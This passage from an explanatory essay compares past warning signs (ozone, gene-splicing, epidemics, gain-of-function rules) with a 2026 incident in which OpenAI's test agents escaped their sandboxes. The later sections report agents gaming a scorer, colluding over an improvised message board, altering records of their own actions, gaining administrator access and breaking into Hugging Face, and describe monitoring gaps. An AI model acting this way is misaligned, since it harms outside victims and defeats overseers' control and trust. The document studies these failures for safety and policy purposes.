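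These accounts are compatible. DuPont could have known enough about possible substitutes to stop fighting a treaty without being able to replace every CFC. The early research probably made agreement easier, and the agreement then gave other companies a reason to do the remaining research. Replacing the chemicals also created a problem that the original ozone prediction did not cover. According to *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023), about 15 per cent of the alternatives are hydrofluorocarbons that strongly warm the climate.

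### How far AI resembles these cases

Chemists and biologists each had a mechanism they could test. Chemists could look for CFCs and chlorine in the stratosphere, and biologists could check whether laboratory bacteria survived in the gut. For AI misuse, researchers can test whether a model helps people with particular steps in making a weapon. Loss of control is harder to test, because the main worry is about systems more capable than the ones available to study today. But the ozone models were also poor at forecasting and failed to predict the ozone hole. Governments acted on a convincing account of how the damage could happen, without waiting for an accurate forecast of when it would happen.

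The ozone scientists also had a physical quantity to measure. Chlorine over Antarctica roughly tripled from its natural concentration of 0.6 parts per billion without any visible effect, and then, somewhere above two parts per billion, the springtime ozone collapsed. Someone measuring chlorine could have seen the cause building up for decades before ozone measurements gave much reason to worry. The closest equivalent for AI may be the computing power that developers use to train a model. It is measurable, and more of it tends to make models more capable, but developers also find ways to get more ability from the same amount. Nobody has established a link between computing power and misalignment as direct as the one between chlorine and ozone.

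Restraint was easier to organise because few people had to agree. A few chemical companies made the CFCs used in thousands of products, so governments could limit production without inspecting every refrigerator. Gene splicing was a small field with one main funder. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds only six historical cases that resemble AI development, and suggests that private actors are more likely to restrain themselves when their field is small, the risk is salient and governments might otherwise intervene. Support from respected scientists also helps. Grace wrote in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI risk. That is less true after the calls in 2026 to slow AI development (covered later).

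AI partly fits this pattern, since only a few companies train the most capable models, though they are competing for much larger profits than the biologists were in 1974. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees thinks competition and commercial pressure would make a consensus like Asilomar's harder to reach today. But commercial involvement does not always weaken safety. Once the gene-splicing rules existed, companies followed them more carefully than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to comply.

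AI probably differs most from these cases in how much restraint would require developers to give up. The biologists gave up two types of experiment for about seven months and could carry on with nearly everything else. Grace notes that they kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. Refrigerator makers could change the chemical and still sell refrigerators. But an AI company that holds back its most capable model gives up the product itself, and it has no substitute with the same abilities but without the danger. The gene-splicing pause is therefore a better precedent for holding off on a few especially dangerous experiments than for halting AI development.

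Asilomar's containment levels are also more relevant to testing AI than to releasing it. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that the conference led people to equate containment with safety, which does not work for organisms meant for release, such as modified crops. An AI developer can test a model in a closed computer environment, but most models are built for customers to use outside it.

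Both groups could revise their rules as they learned more. The Asilomar organisers called their risk ratings provisional, and the NIH relaxed its rules once the danger looked smaller. The Montreal Protocol set up expert panels to review the evidence, and governments tightened the limits when the threat appeared greater than they had thought. AI developers and regulators could also plan for revision by agreeing, before they impose a limit, which test results would justify loosening or tightening it.

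## SARS, Ebola and Covid-19: repeated warnings and partial responses

Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol soon after learning that ozone loss was worse than expected. They have also changed their rules on epidemics after large outbreaks, but more slowly, and often only enough to correct the most obvious failure in the last response. They could have learned from several smaller outbreaks before Covid-19. Some people who work on AI risk treat the response to Covid-19 as a test of how governments would respond to a serious AI warning. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks governments failed it.

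### SARS, Ebola and the duty to report

In 2003 a new coronavirus disease, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), spread from China to other countries. Chinese officials were slow to tell the rest of the world about it. Health authorities then cooperated closely and contained the disease within four months.

Two years later the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, revised the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The old regulations required governments to report only a few named diseases, so they did not cover a new one like SARS. Governments must now report any event that might become an international emergency. To decide, they consider whether the event is serious or unusual, and whether it could spread abroad or lead to restrictions on travel and trade. WHO can also act on reports from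 other sources, such as the news media, and ask the government to confirm them.

This was an improvement, but WHO cannot punish a government for failing to report an outbreak, and other countries may punish it for reporting one. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in late 2021, many countries restricted travel from southern Africa. American pilots who report a mistake to NASA get some protection from penalties, but a government that reports an outbreak can expect to lose tourists and trade.

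The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed that a duty to report outbreaks was not enough, because the organisation receiving the reports also had to be willing to act on them. WHO knew about the outbreak for months before it declared an international emergency, and critics said the declaration came far too late. WHO later reorganised its emergency work, but governments made no new binding agreement.

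### South Korea after MERS

South Korea is the clearest case of a country learning from a smaller outbreak. A few years before Covid-19, a traveller brought in Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, which spread through hospitals. The government was slow to name the hospitals with cases, which angered the public. Afterwards, South Korea let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency and gave investigators wider powers to trace an infected person's movements, including through phone location and bank card records.

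The United States, which had not had a large outbreak of SARS or MERS, confirmed its first Covid-19 case in January 2020, at almost the same time as South Korea. South Korea approved a commercial test within weeks and was soon testing on a large scale. In the United States, the federal government's first test kits were faulty, and the rules made it hard for other laboratories to use their own tests, so the virus spread for weeks with little testing. Over the first year of the pandemic, South Korea's death rate was a small fraction of the American rate.

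A delay of a few weeks matters because infections grow exponentially. Suppose new infections in an outbreak double every three days and investigators can trace 500 new cases a day. If they start when there are 100 new cases a day, they can trace them all. If they start 12 days later, after four doublings, there are 1,600 new cases a day and they miss more than two-thirds. The people they miss infect others, and the backlog grows.

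Tracing also has to reach a minimum level to stop an outbreak. If each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, and tracing prevents a share f of those infections, the average falls to

2.5 × (1 − f).

The outbreak shrinks only if each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average, which requires tracing more than 60 per cent of infections in time. A country that traces half of them slows the outbreak but does not end it. Small differences in preparation can therefore lead to large differences in deaths.

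But MERS does not explain the whole difference between South Korea and the United States. South Korea's only land border is closed, which makes arrivals easier to control, and its people were already used to wearing masks. Many of its early cases belonged to one religious group, so investigators knew where to look. In the United States, states made many of their own decisions, and national politicians disagreed about how serious Covid-19 was. Experience of an earlier outbreak was also neither necessary nor enough for a good result. New Zealand had never had a large outbreak of SARS or MERS but did very well, mainly by closing its borders early. Canada had a serious SARS outbreak in Toronto and still had a much higher death rate than South Korea. Recent experience probably did help South Korea, especially with testing, where a specific legal change led to a specific action in 2020.

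### An unfinished pandemic agreement

Covid-19 killed far more people than the earlier outbreaks, with estimates ranging from 15 million to 35 million extra deaths. It also led to more ambitious international measures. In 2024, governments amended the health regulations again, adding a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". On 20 May 2025, they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding.

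The agreement is not yet in force, and countries cannot sign it yet because governments left an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them to be negotiated later. They missed the original deadline of May 2026 and extended it by a year. Another round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, and governments again promised to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

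The dispute is about what a country should get in return for sharing a dangerous virus. Drug companies need samples or genetic sequences to make vaccines. During Covid-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply, and many poorer countries concluded that they could share information and still have to wait for the vaccine. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production of relevant products in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex must specify which manufacturers this covers and what they must sign.

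Developed countries want companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026. This would speed up research, but nobody could tell which company had used a sequence and owed something for it. African countries have proposed that samples and data stay with countries or regional bodies, and that manufacturers have to sign contracts before using them. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Pakistan's argument that countries will share confidently "when they can see what comes back".

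Governments agreed to negotiate the treaty in December 2021, so even if they meet the new deadline, the text will have taken almost five and a half years. They agreed the two nuclear treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but those treaties were much narrower, and a government risks little beyond embarrassment by warning a neighbour about radiation. The pandemic annex has to divide up scarce and valuable products. It also has to work without the United States, which rejected the 2024 amendments and says it left WHO on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article critical of the agreement.

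### Soares's argument

In early 2021 Soares advised people in the effective altruism movement to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. His test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, such as by helping it spread or infect new species. Researchers do this to learn how viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape.

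In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) concluded that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" by October 2022. Governments were nowhere near a global ban on gain-of-function research, the United States was still funding it, and nobody was putting serious money into better defences. Soares thought this should have been a much easier problem than AI, because governments fund many of the laboratories and could stop the work by ending that funding, and only a few researchers would lose much. AI companies have enormous commercial reasons to continue, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He argued that if governments would not act on the easier problem after a real pandemic, people should not expect an AI warning to make them act on the harder one.

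Soares considers two reasons for more hope. One is that AI may need only small and imprecise government interventions, which he finds hard to believe. The other is that the people giving good advice on pandemics were too junior to be heard and will have more influence in 20 years. He has some sympathy for this, but says anyone who relies on it must explain why such advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

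The argument depends on a gain-of-function ban being easier than restraining AI, which is not obvious. Few people profit from the research, but few voters think about it either, so a politician gains little by restricting it. AI has richer defenders, but it could also have many more opponents, since it affects people's jobs and their children's schoolwork. Soares is probably right that AI is harder to restrain overall, because so much money and national rivalry are involved, but public attention may make it easier in one respect.

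### What kind of warning Covid-19 was

Scientists still disagree about whether the Covid-19 virus passed naturally from animals to people or came from a laboratory accident in Wuhan. This matters for Soares's argument because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the virus spread naturally, the most relevant measures would be watching for new animal diseases and controlling the wildlife trade. Even a laboratory accident might not have involved gain-of-function research, since a researcher could have caught an unmodified virus collected from bats.

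So Covid-19 was a strong warning about pandemics and a more ambiguous one about engineered viruses. A government that failed to ban gain-of-function research had not necessarily ignored a clear message. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence about how it would respond to an accident that everyone agreed an AI system had caused. (People may well dispute the cause of an AI accident too, as a later section covers.)

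Uncertainty does not fully excuse inaction, though. If there was even a 1 in 10 chance that this kind of research had caused a pandemic that killed 20 million people, the expected number of deaths from the research would be two million. That is a strong reason for strict controls unless the research saves lives on a similar scale. Governments had also seen how much damage one new virus could do, wherever it came from, which should have made them more careful about creating others.

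### The American restrictions of 2025 and 2026

Some readers of Soares's post replied that he had given up too soon. One pointed out that campaigners in other fields expect to wait 6 to 10 years for major legislation. Another asked whether he would change his mind if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. Governments did not act that quickly, but the United States has since gone further than he expected.

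In 2025 an executive order from President Trump, whose administration favoured the laboratory explanation, suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The full rules followed in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. They prohibit federal funding for research that meets two conditions:

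- it aims to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, making a vaccine less effective or recreating an extinct pathogen;
- it could have "significant negative societal consequences".

If a project only might produce such an outcome, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years. Wain-Hobson, a campaigner for restrictions, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and says that it covers the well-known experiments in which scientists adapted bird flu to spread between mammals.

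AI Impacts' finding that the laboratory hypothesis had led to no significant change in policy is therefore probably out of date. But the restrictions are much weaker than the global ban Soares wanted. They apply to federal money, and according to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would need further legislation. Other countries can continue the research. Parts of the system were unfinished in the autumn of 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the planned start, while the policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance. The 2025 suspension remains in place until agencies have issued that guidance and the new review system exists.

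Scientists also disagree about whether the policy will make people safer. The American Society for Microbiology said in a statement that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories would hinder work on infectious diseases. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards raising standards abroad, but that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Even some supporters of tighter regulation worry that the wording is too vague to show which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The second condition is the problem, because scientists can measure whether a virus spreads more easily but have to guess at the consequences for society. The rules could remove one danger but increase another if cautious universities also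 stop useful vaccine research.

The policy is good evidence that governments sometimes act after a warning, but weaker evidence that the warning caused them to act, because the change came more than five years after the pandemic began and under a new president. The same government was also leaving WHO, so it tightened rules at home while cooperating less abroad.

### The value of a partial response

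Soares was asking whether governments would respond adequately, and a restriction can be inadequate and still be worth having. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a laboratory somewhere causes a pandemic. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

If restrictions halve the yearly risk, the chance falls to about 22 per cent, which is a large benefit even though the danger remains. Partial measures are more useful when the yearly risk is already low. In the Asilomar example, halving the risk achieved very little because escapes were happening every month or two.

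Their effect also depends on whether the dangerous work moves elsewhere. If the United States paid for 60 per cent of the riskiest experiments and all of those stopped, the total would fall by 60 per cent. If half of those moved to private or foreign laboratories instead, the total would fall by only 30 per cent, and the experiments that moved might have worse safety precautions.

In the discussion of Soares's post, one of his defenders accepted that marginal improvements in government might help, but argued that a plan for AI should not fail completely if governments behave no better than usual. This claim is more modest than the post's title, and the history of pandemics supports it. South Korea prepared well after one outbreak, while governments have spent years negotiating an agreement that nobody can yet sign. Someone planning for an AI warning could reasonably expect some useful national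 measures without relying on a quick global one.

However, the American policy on virus research would be hard to copy for AI. The government could restrict much of the virus research by refusing to pay for it, but private companies pay to develop the most capable AI models. To stop them, the government would need the kind of law that it still lacks for privately funded virus research.

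## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: the AI incidents of 2026

When Soares wrote about warning shots in 2022, he had to use the response to a pandemic to guess how people would respond to an AI accident. There was an AI accident to study by July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents in a closed computer environment that month when hundreds of them, without being told to, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen similar behavior from agents in May and June, and had restarted the tests on 7 July after a pause of about two days.

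### The test

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access and no permitted contact with other agents. It could install software only from an internal package store. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks to see what the models could do without them.

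Many of the tasks were impossible, since it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be used as intended. The ExploitGym developers estimated that roughly 30 to 40 per cent were impossible, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counts 198 tasks, or 22 per cent, that none of its models had solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

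About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the package store, where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

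Most of the messages were about cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also found the ExploitGym research paper, and they took it to mean that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information.

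The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other test runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face passwords that people had accidentally exposed online. The next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 of them, copied four private collections of code and obtained a limited amount of other private data.

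None of this could have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent obtained the flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

The number of agents made an escape much more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. A developer who tests one agent will almost certainly see no escape. With 20,000 agents working independently, the chance of at least one escape is

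1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent.

The expected number of escapes is only two if the agents cannot communicate, but if they share a message board, one agent's escape can let out all the others. An event tree that treated each sandbox as a separate safeguard would leave out this possibility.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses AI to pick out serious alerts, flagged it. The company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. Staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the staff used a freely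 downloadable model instead.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its own research systems. Agents had broken into those systems too, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for the monitoring tool itself. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They told Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of the passwords while responding to its break-in. From this, OpenAI realised that its models were probably the attackers, and it told the public on 21 July.

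By the time of the alert, agents had been getting onto the internet for 11 days. Luck may also have limited the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running almost simultaneously, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process stopped them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked the agents out only after these coordinators had stopped.

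### What the agents were trying to do

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that understanding the scorer was the more important motive, because many of the agents had already judged their tasks impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as Wijk and colleagues' report, includes both explanations.

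If the agents were only looking for answers, a developer could prevent similar incidents by keeping the answers off the internet. But agents that try to fool whatever is judging them could cause trouble in any task they don't expect to pass honestly.

The investigators inferred these motives mainly from the agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. The reasoning shows that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One stopped because it had not been asked to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical. We won't." But refusal was unusual. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent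 joined in. (Some also altered records of their own actions, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people. A later section covers what this implies about concealment.)

OpenAI found part of the explanation in how it had trained the research model. During one training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them when their normal tools did not work, and they were sometimes rewarded for it. For example, one agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI also thinks training agents to cooperate through an official tool led them to cooperate through unofficial channels.

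So the agents could attack another company without a hostile goal of their own. They were pursuing a high score, with the persistence and teamwork that OpenAI had trained into them. But the experiments in which agents sacrificed their own chances complicate this explanation, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to volunteer.

### The signs in May and June

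OpenAI's technical report describes a series of smaller events:

- On 8 May, an agent in training could not open some links it needed and tried to reach the internet through the package store. It failed.
- On 12 May, an agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents started finding such notes the next day, and the store gradually became a message board.
- By 26 May, agents had used the store to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
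- On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the store.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. Staff discovered the administrator-level break-in the next day and took the store offline.
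- On 7 July, after closing the weaknesses it knew about, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

By the following day, the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

These were precursor events in the strict sense, because the small events and the large one had the same causes: agents had tasks they could not complete, and they habitually left messages in a shared store. At Texas City, by contrast, sprained ankles had almost nothing to do with the explosion. The first signs also came two months ahead, and staff noticed some of them at the time, but OpenAI failed to pass on what they had seen and work out what it meant. It says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or did not appreciate its importance, although one team had seen it in use in May and the staff on call had identified it in June. This resembles what Vaughan calls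 structural secrecy.

The evidence for normalisation of deviance is weaker. OpenAI's staff had seen smaller escapes before July. The decision of 27 June looks like acceptance, but it was a single judgement by the staff on call, and OpenAI does not give their reasons. NASA's managers, by contrast, spent several years raising the amount of damage they would tolerate. OpenAI's staff took the store offline within a day of the crash, though they treated the problem as a fault in the store's security.

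Probably the most important mistake was that OpenAI closed only particular routes out of the sandbox. It still gave the same kinds of impossible tasks to agents with the same tendency to look for workarounds.

Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI picked them out after it knew what had happened, and it does not say how many other alerts its staff investigated in those months and correctly dismissed. But the staff on call had made roughly the right diagnosis on 27 June, without the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI's judgement differs slightly between the two documents it published on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have" done so.

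OpenAI already used software to monitor agents' chains of thought in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew which behaviour to look for.

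### What outsiders could check

Almost everything known about the events of May and June comes from OpenAI. Its account is believable because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check whether it is complete. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues would investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they reviewed was from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to leave out how well the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had developed in training, and whether OpenAI had responded properly. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

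They also had only six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do much of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

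An air accident investigation depends much less on the organisation under investigation. After the TWA crash, the NTSB could reject the FAA's account of what it had known. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to test OpenAI's claims about who knew what. They acknowledge that they considered whether a critical report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to make that trade-off.

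Just before the inquiry began, METR had called for a more thorough investigation. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to find out whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expected this to take weeks or months.

### More incidents

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its technology, The Indian Express reported.

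The number of disclosures could have risen even if the number of incidents had not, because companies were searching their records more carefully and had a new reason to publish what they found. But the disclosures weaken OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That exact combination may well have been rare, but it apparently was not rare for agents to get out of a test and into somebody else's computers.

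### A warning shot, a bad test or a loss of control

OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, but at first it put more emphasis on its models' abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the attack showed how good the models were at cybersecurity and that it was important to make those skills available. By late August, OpenAI was describing the attack as evidence that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

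Theo Bearman, a former British government official now at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the incident "a quintessential warning shot" the day after OpenAI's announcement. He wanted regulation to cover the powerful models that companies use internally. This is a good point whether or not the incident counts as a warning shot, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a law that required testing only before a public release would not have applied to it.

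Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". She said people were confusing autonomy with "faulty reward functions" and that few of them understood the limits of sandboxes, Common Dreams reported. According to Khlaaf, OpenAI had given the models both the task they were doing and the access they used.

Later evidence supports much of this. OpenAI had rewarded similar cheating in training, set impossible tasks and left its monitoring off. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that its public models use, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold. But Khlaaf commented before the detailed reports came out, and they contradict her on one point. OpenAI had not given the agents access to the internet or to each other, and the instructions for each task said which flaw to use.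 The agents' own reasoning shows that many recognised these limits and went past them.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the methods were familiar and only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, so the main lessons are old ones about isolating software and protecting passwords. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* also argues that little about the hack was new, and asks why it got people's attention when other events had not. One likely reason is that it had a victim outside OpenAI. The agents had been escaping since May, but nobody outside the company had known.

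A faulty reward is still a cause for concern, because rewarding the wrong behaviour is one of the main ways researchers expect misalignment to arise. Khlaaf and the people she criticises therefore agree on much of what went wrong. They disagree about whether developers can fix it with better tests and stronger sandboxes, and whether those fixes will still work on more capable models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI catastrophes, doubted in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that more capable models would necessarily escape human control. They thought much would depend on the organisations using them. According to The Indian Express, they now accept that companies have been worse at basic controls than they expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak controls. They still do not think people are losing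 control of AI. The agents were trying to complete tasks they had been given, people could intervene, and there is little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this was not a full loss of control, since OpenAI began shutting down the tests soon after it investigated the alert. But OpenAI could not intervene until it knew there was a problem, and by then the agents had gained administrator access to part of the computer system it used to run its sandboxes. I would therefore count the incident as a precursor of a loss of control. Part of the chain of events that leads to one occurred, but the agents never tried to keep running after people decided to stop them, and nobody knows what they would have done.

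Word choice can also affect who gets the blame. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies present AI as autonomous when a failure is spectacular and as a mere tool when the harm is ordinary. Either description moves responsibility away from the company. She added that if only the developers are thought to understand the technology, they also get to define its risks. OpenAI's talk of a warning "for the world" partly fits her description. But the company also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and published a list of its own mistakes, which a company trying only to shift the blame would probably have avoided.

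### What changed afterwards

Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for a public record of everything the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported. These were requests that OpenAI was free to refuse. Most of the other early responses were voluntary too:

| When (2026) | Response | Legally binding? | Source |
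|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym, then stops all training and use of the research model | No | OpenAI |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees to an outside investigation | No | Wijk and colleagues |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models and delays the release of Astra, its next model | No | OpenAI, Axios |
| Late August | Alabama's attorney general sends OpenAI a subpoena, and other states ask it to preserve documents | The subpoena is | Axios |
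| 26 August | OpenAI announces new rules for monitoring and stopping tests | No | OpenAI |
| September | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI call for slower development | No | The Indian Express |

The subpoena can force OpenAI to hand over evidence, but it does not change how the company tests its models.

The incident clearly caused some of these steps. OpenAI would have had no reason to lock away its research model on 23 July if the model had not attacked anyone. The training pause, which covered reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) on models that OpenAI intended to release, is harder to attribute to the incident. OpenAI attributes its tighter safeguards both to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of Astra, which it later placed in its highest category of cyber risk (covered in a later section). Some pause might therefore have happened anyway. OpenAI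 also already had an incident response plan, a programme of alignment training and the monitoring software, so the incident changed how widely and quickly it applied them.

One of the new rules addresses the decision of 27 June. When the monitoring software raises one of its most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. They therefore need a reason to let the activity continue, whereas in June the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test. Thiokol's engineers had wanted the burden of proof placed the same way on the night before the Challenger launch. The new rule might not have stopped the June test, because that alert came from a different security tool and might not have counted as severe.

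The calls to slow down were the most surprising response. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have usually disagreed about regulation, and their agreement on slowing down made some observers suspicious of their reasons. In late July, Altman was in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). But in September, OpenAI warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer".

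OpenAI's pause is better evidence of a change of mind than its statements, because the pause delayed its research. But both starting and ending the pause were OpenAI's own decisions. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was on hold, while some of its other research was already restarting.

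## When warnings are acted on, and why AI warnings are easy to dispute

Most of what OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack was voluntary. Earlier warnings led to anything from no action at all to binding treaties. Here are the main cases side by side:

| What people observed | Harm | How clear was the cause? | Was a remedy ready? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner flying too low near Dulles, October 1974 | None | Fairly clear | Yes, clearer wording | One airline warned its own pilots, then another airline's crew crashed |
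| Plans for risky gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | None | Hypothetical | Yes, a pause | A voluntary pause, then safety rules |
| Valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, 1977 | None serious | Clear to the engineers who studied it | Yes, new instructions | No new instructions, then Three Mile Island |
| Core damage at Three Mile Island, 1979 | Little radiation, but a cost of over $1 billion | Clear after an inquiry | Mostly | American reforms, no treaty |
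| Damaged O-rings on shuttle flights, 1981–85 | None | Partly clear | No, but NASA could have stopped launches | Launches continued until Challenger |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | No measured harm to people | Unproven until 1988 | For some uses | Montreal Protocol, then stricter limits |
| Explosion at Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe, about 116,000 people evacuated | Clear | Yes, a duty to warn neighbours | Two treaties within five months |
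| SARS, 2003 | An outbreak in several countries | Clear | Yes, a wider duty to report | Revised health regulations |
| Lion Air crash, 2018 | An airliner lost | Clear enough to project more crashes | In development | The 737 MAX kept flying until a second crash |
| Covid-19 | 15 to 35 million extra deaths | Origin disputed | Partly | A treaty not yet in force, American limits on virus research |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 2026 | Some private data copied | Clear who did it, disputed what it meant | Partly | Mostly voluntary steps |

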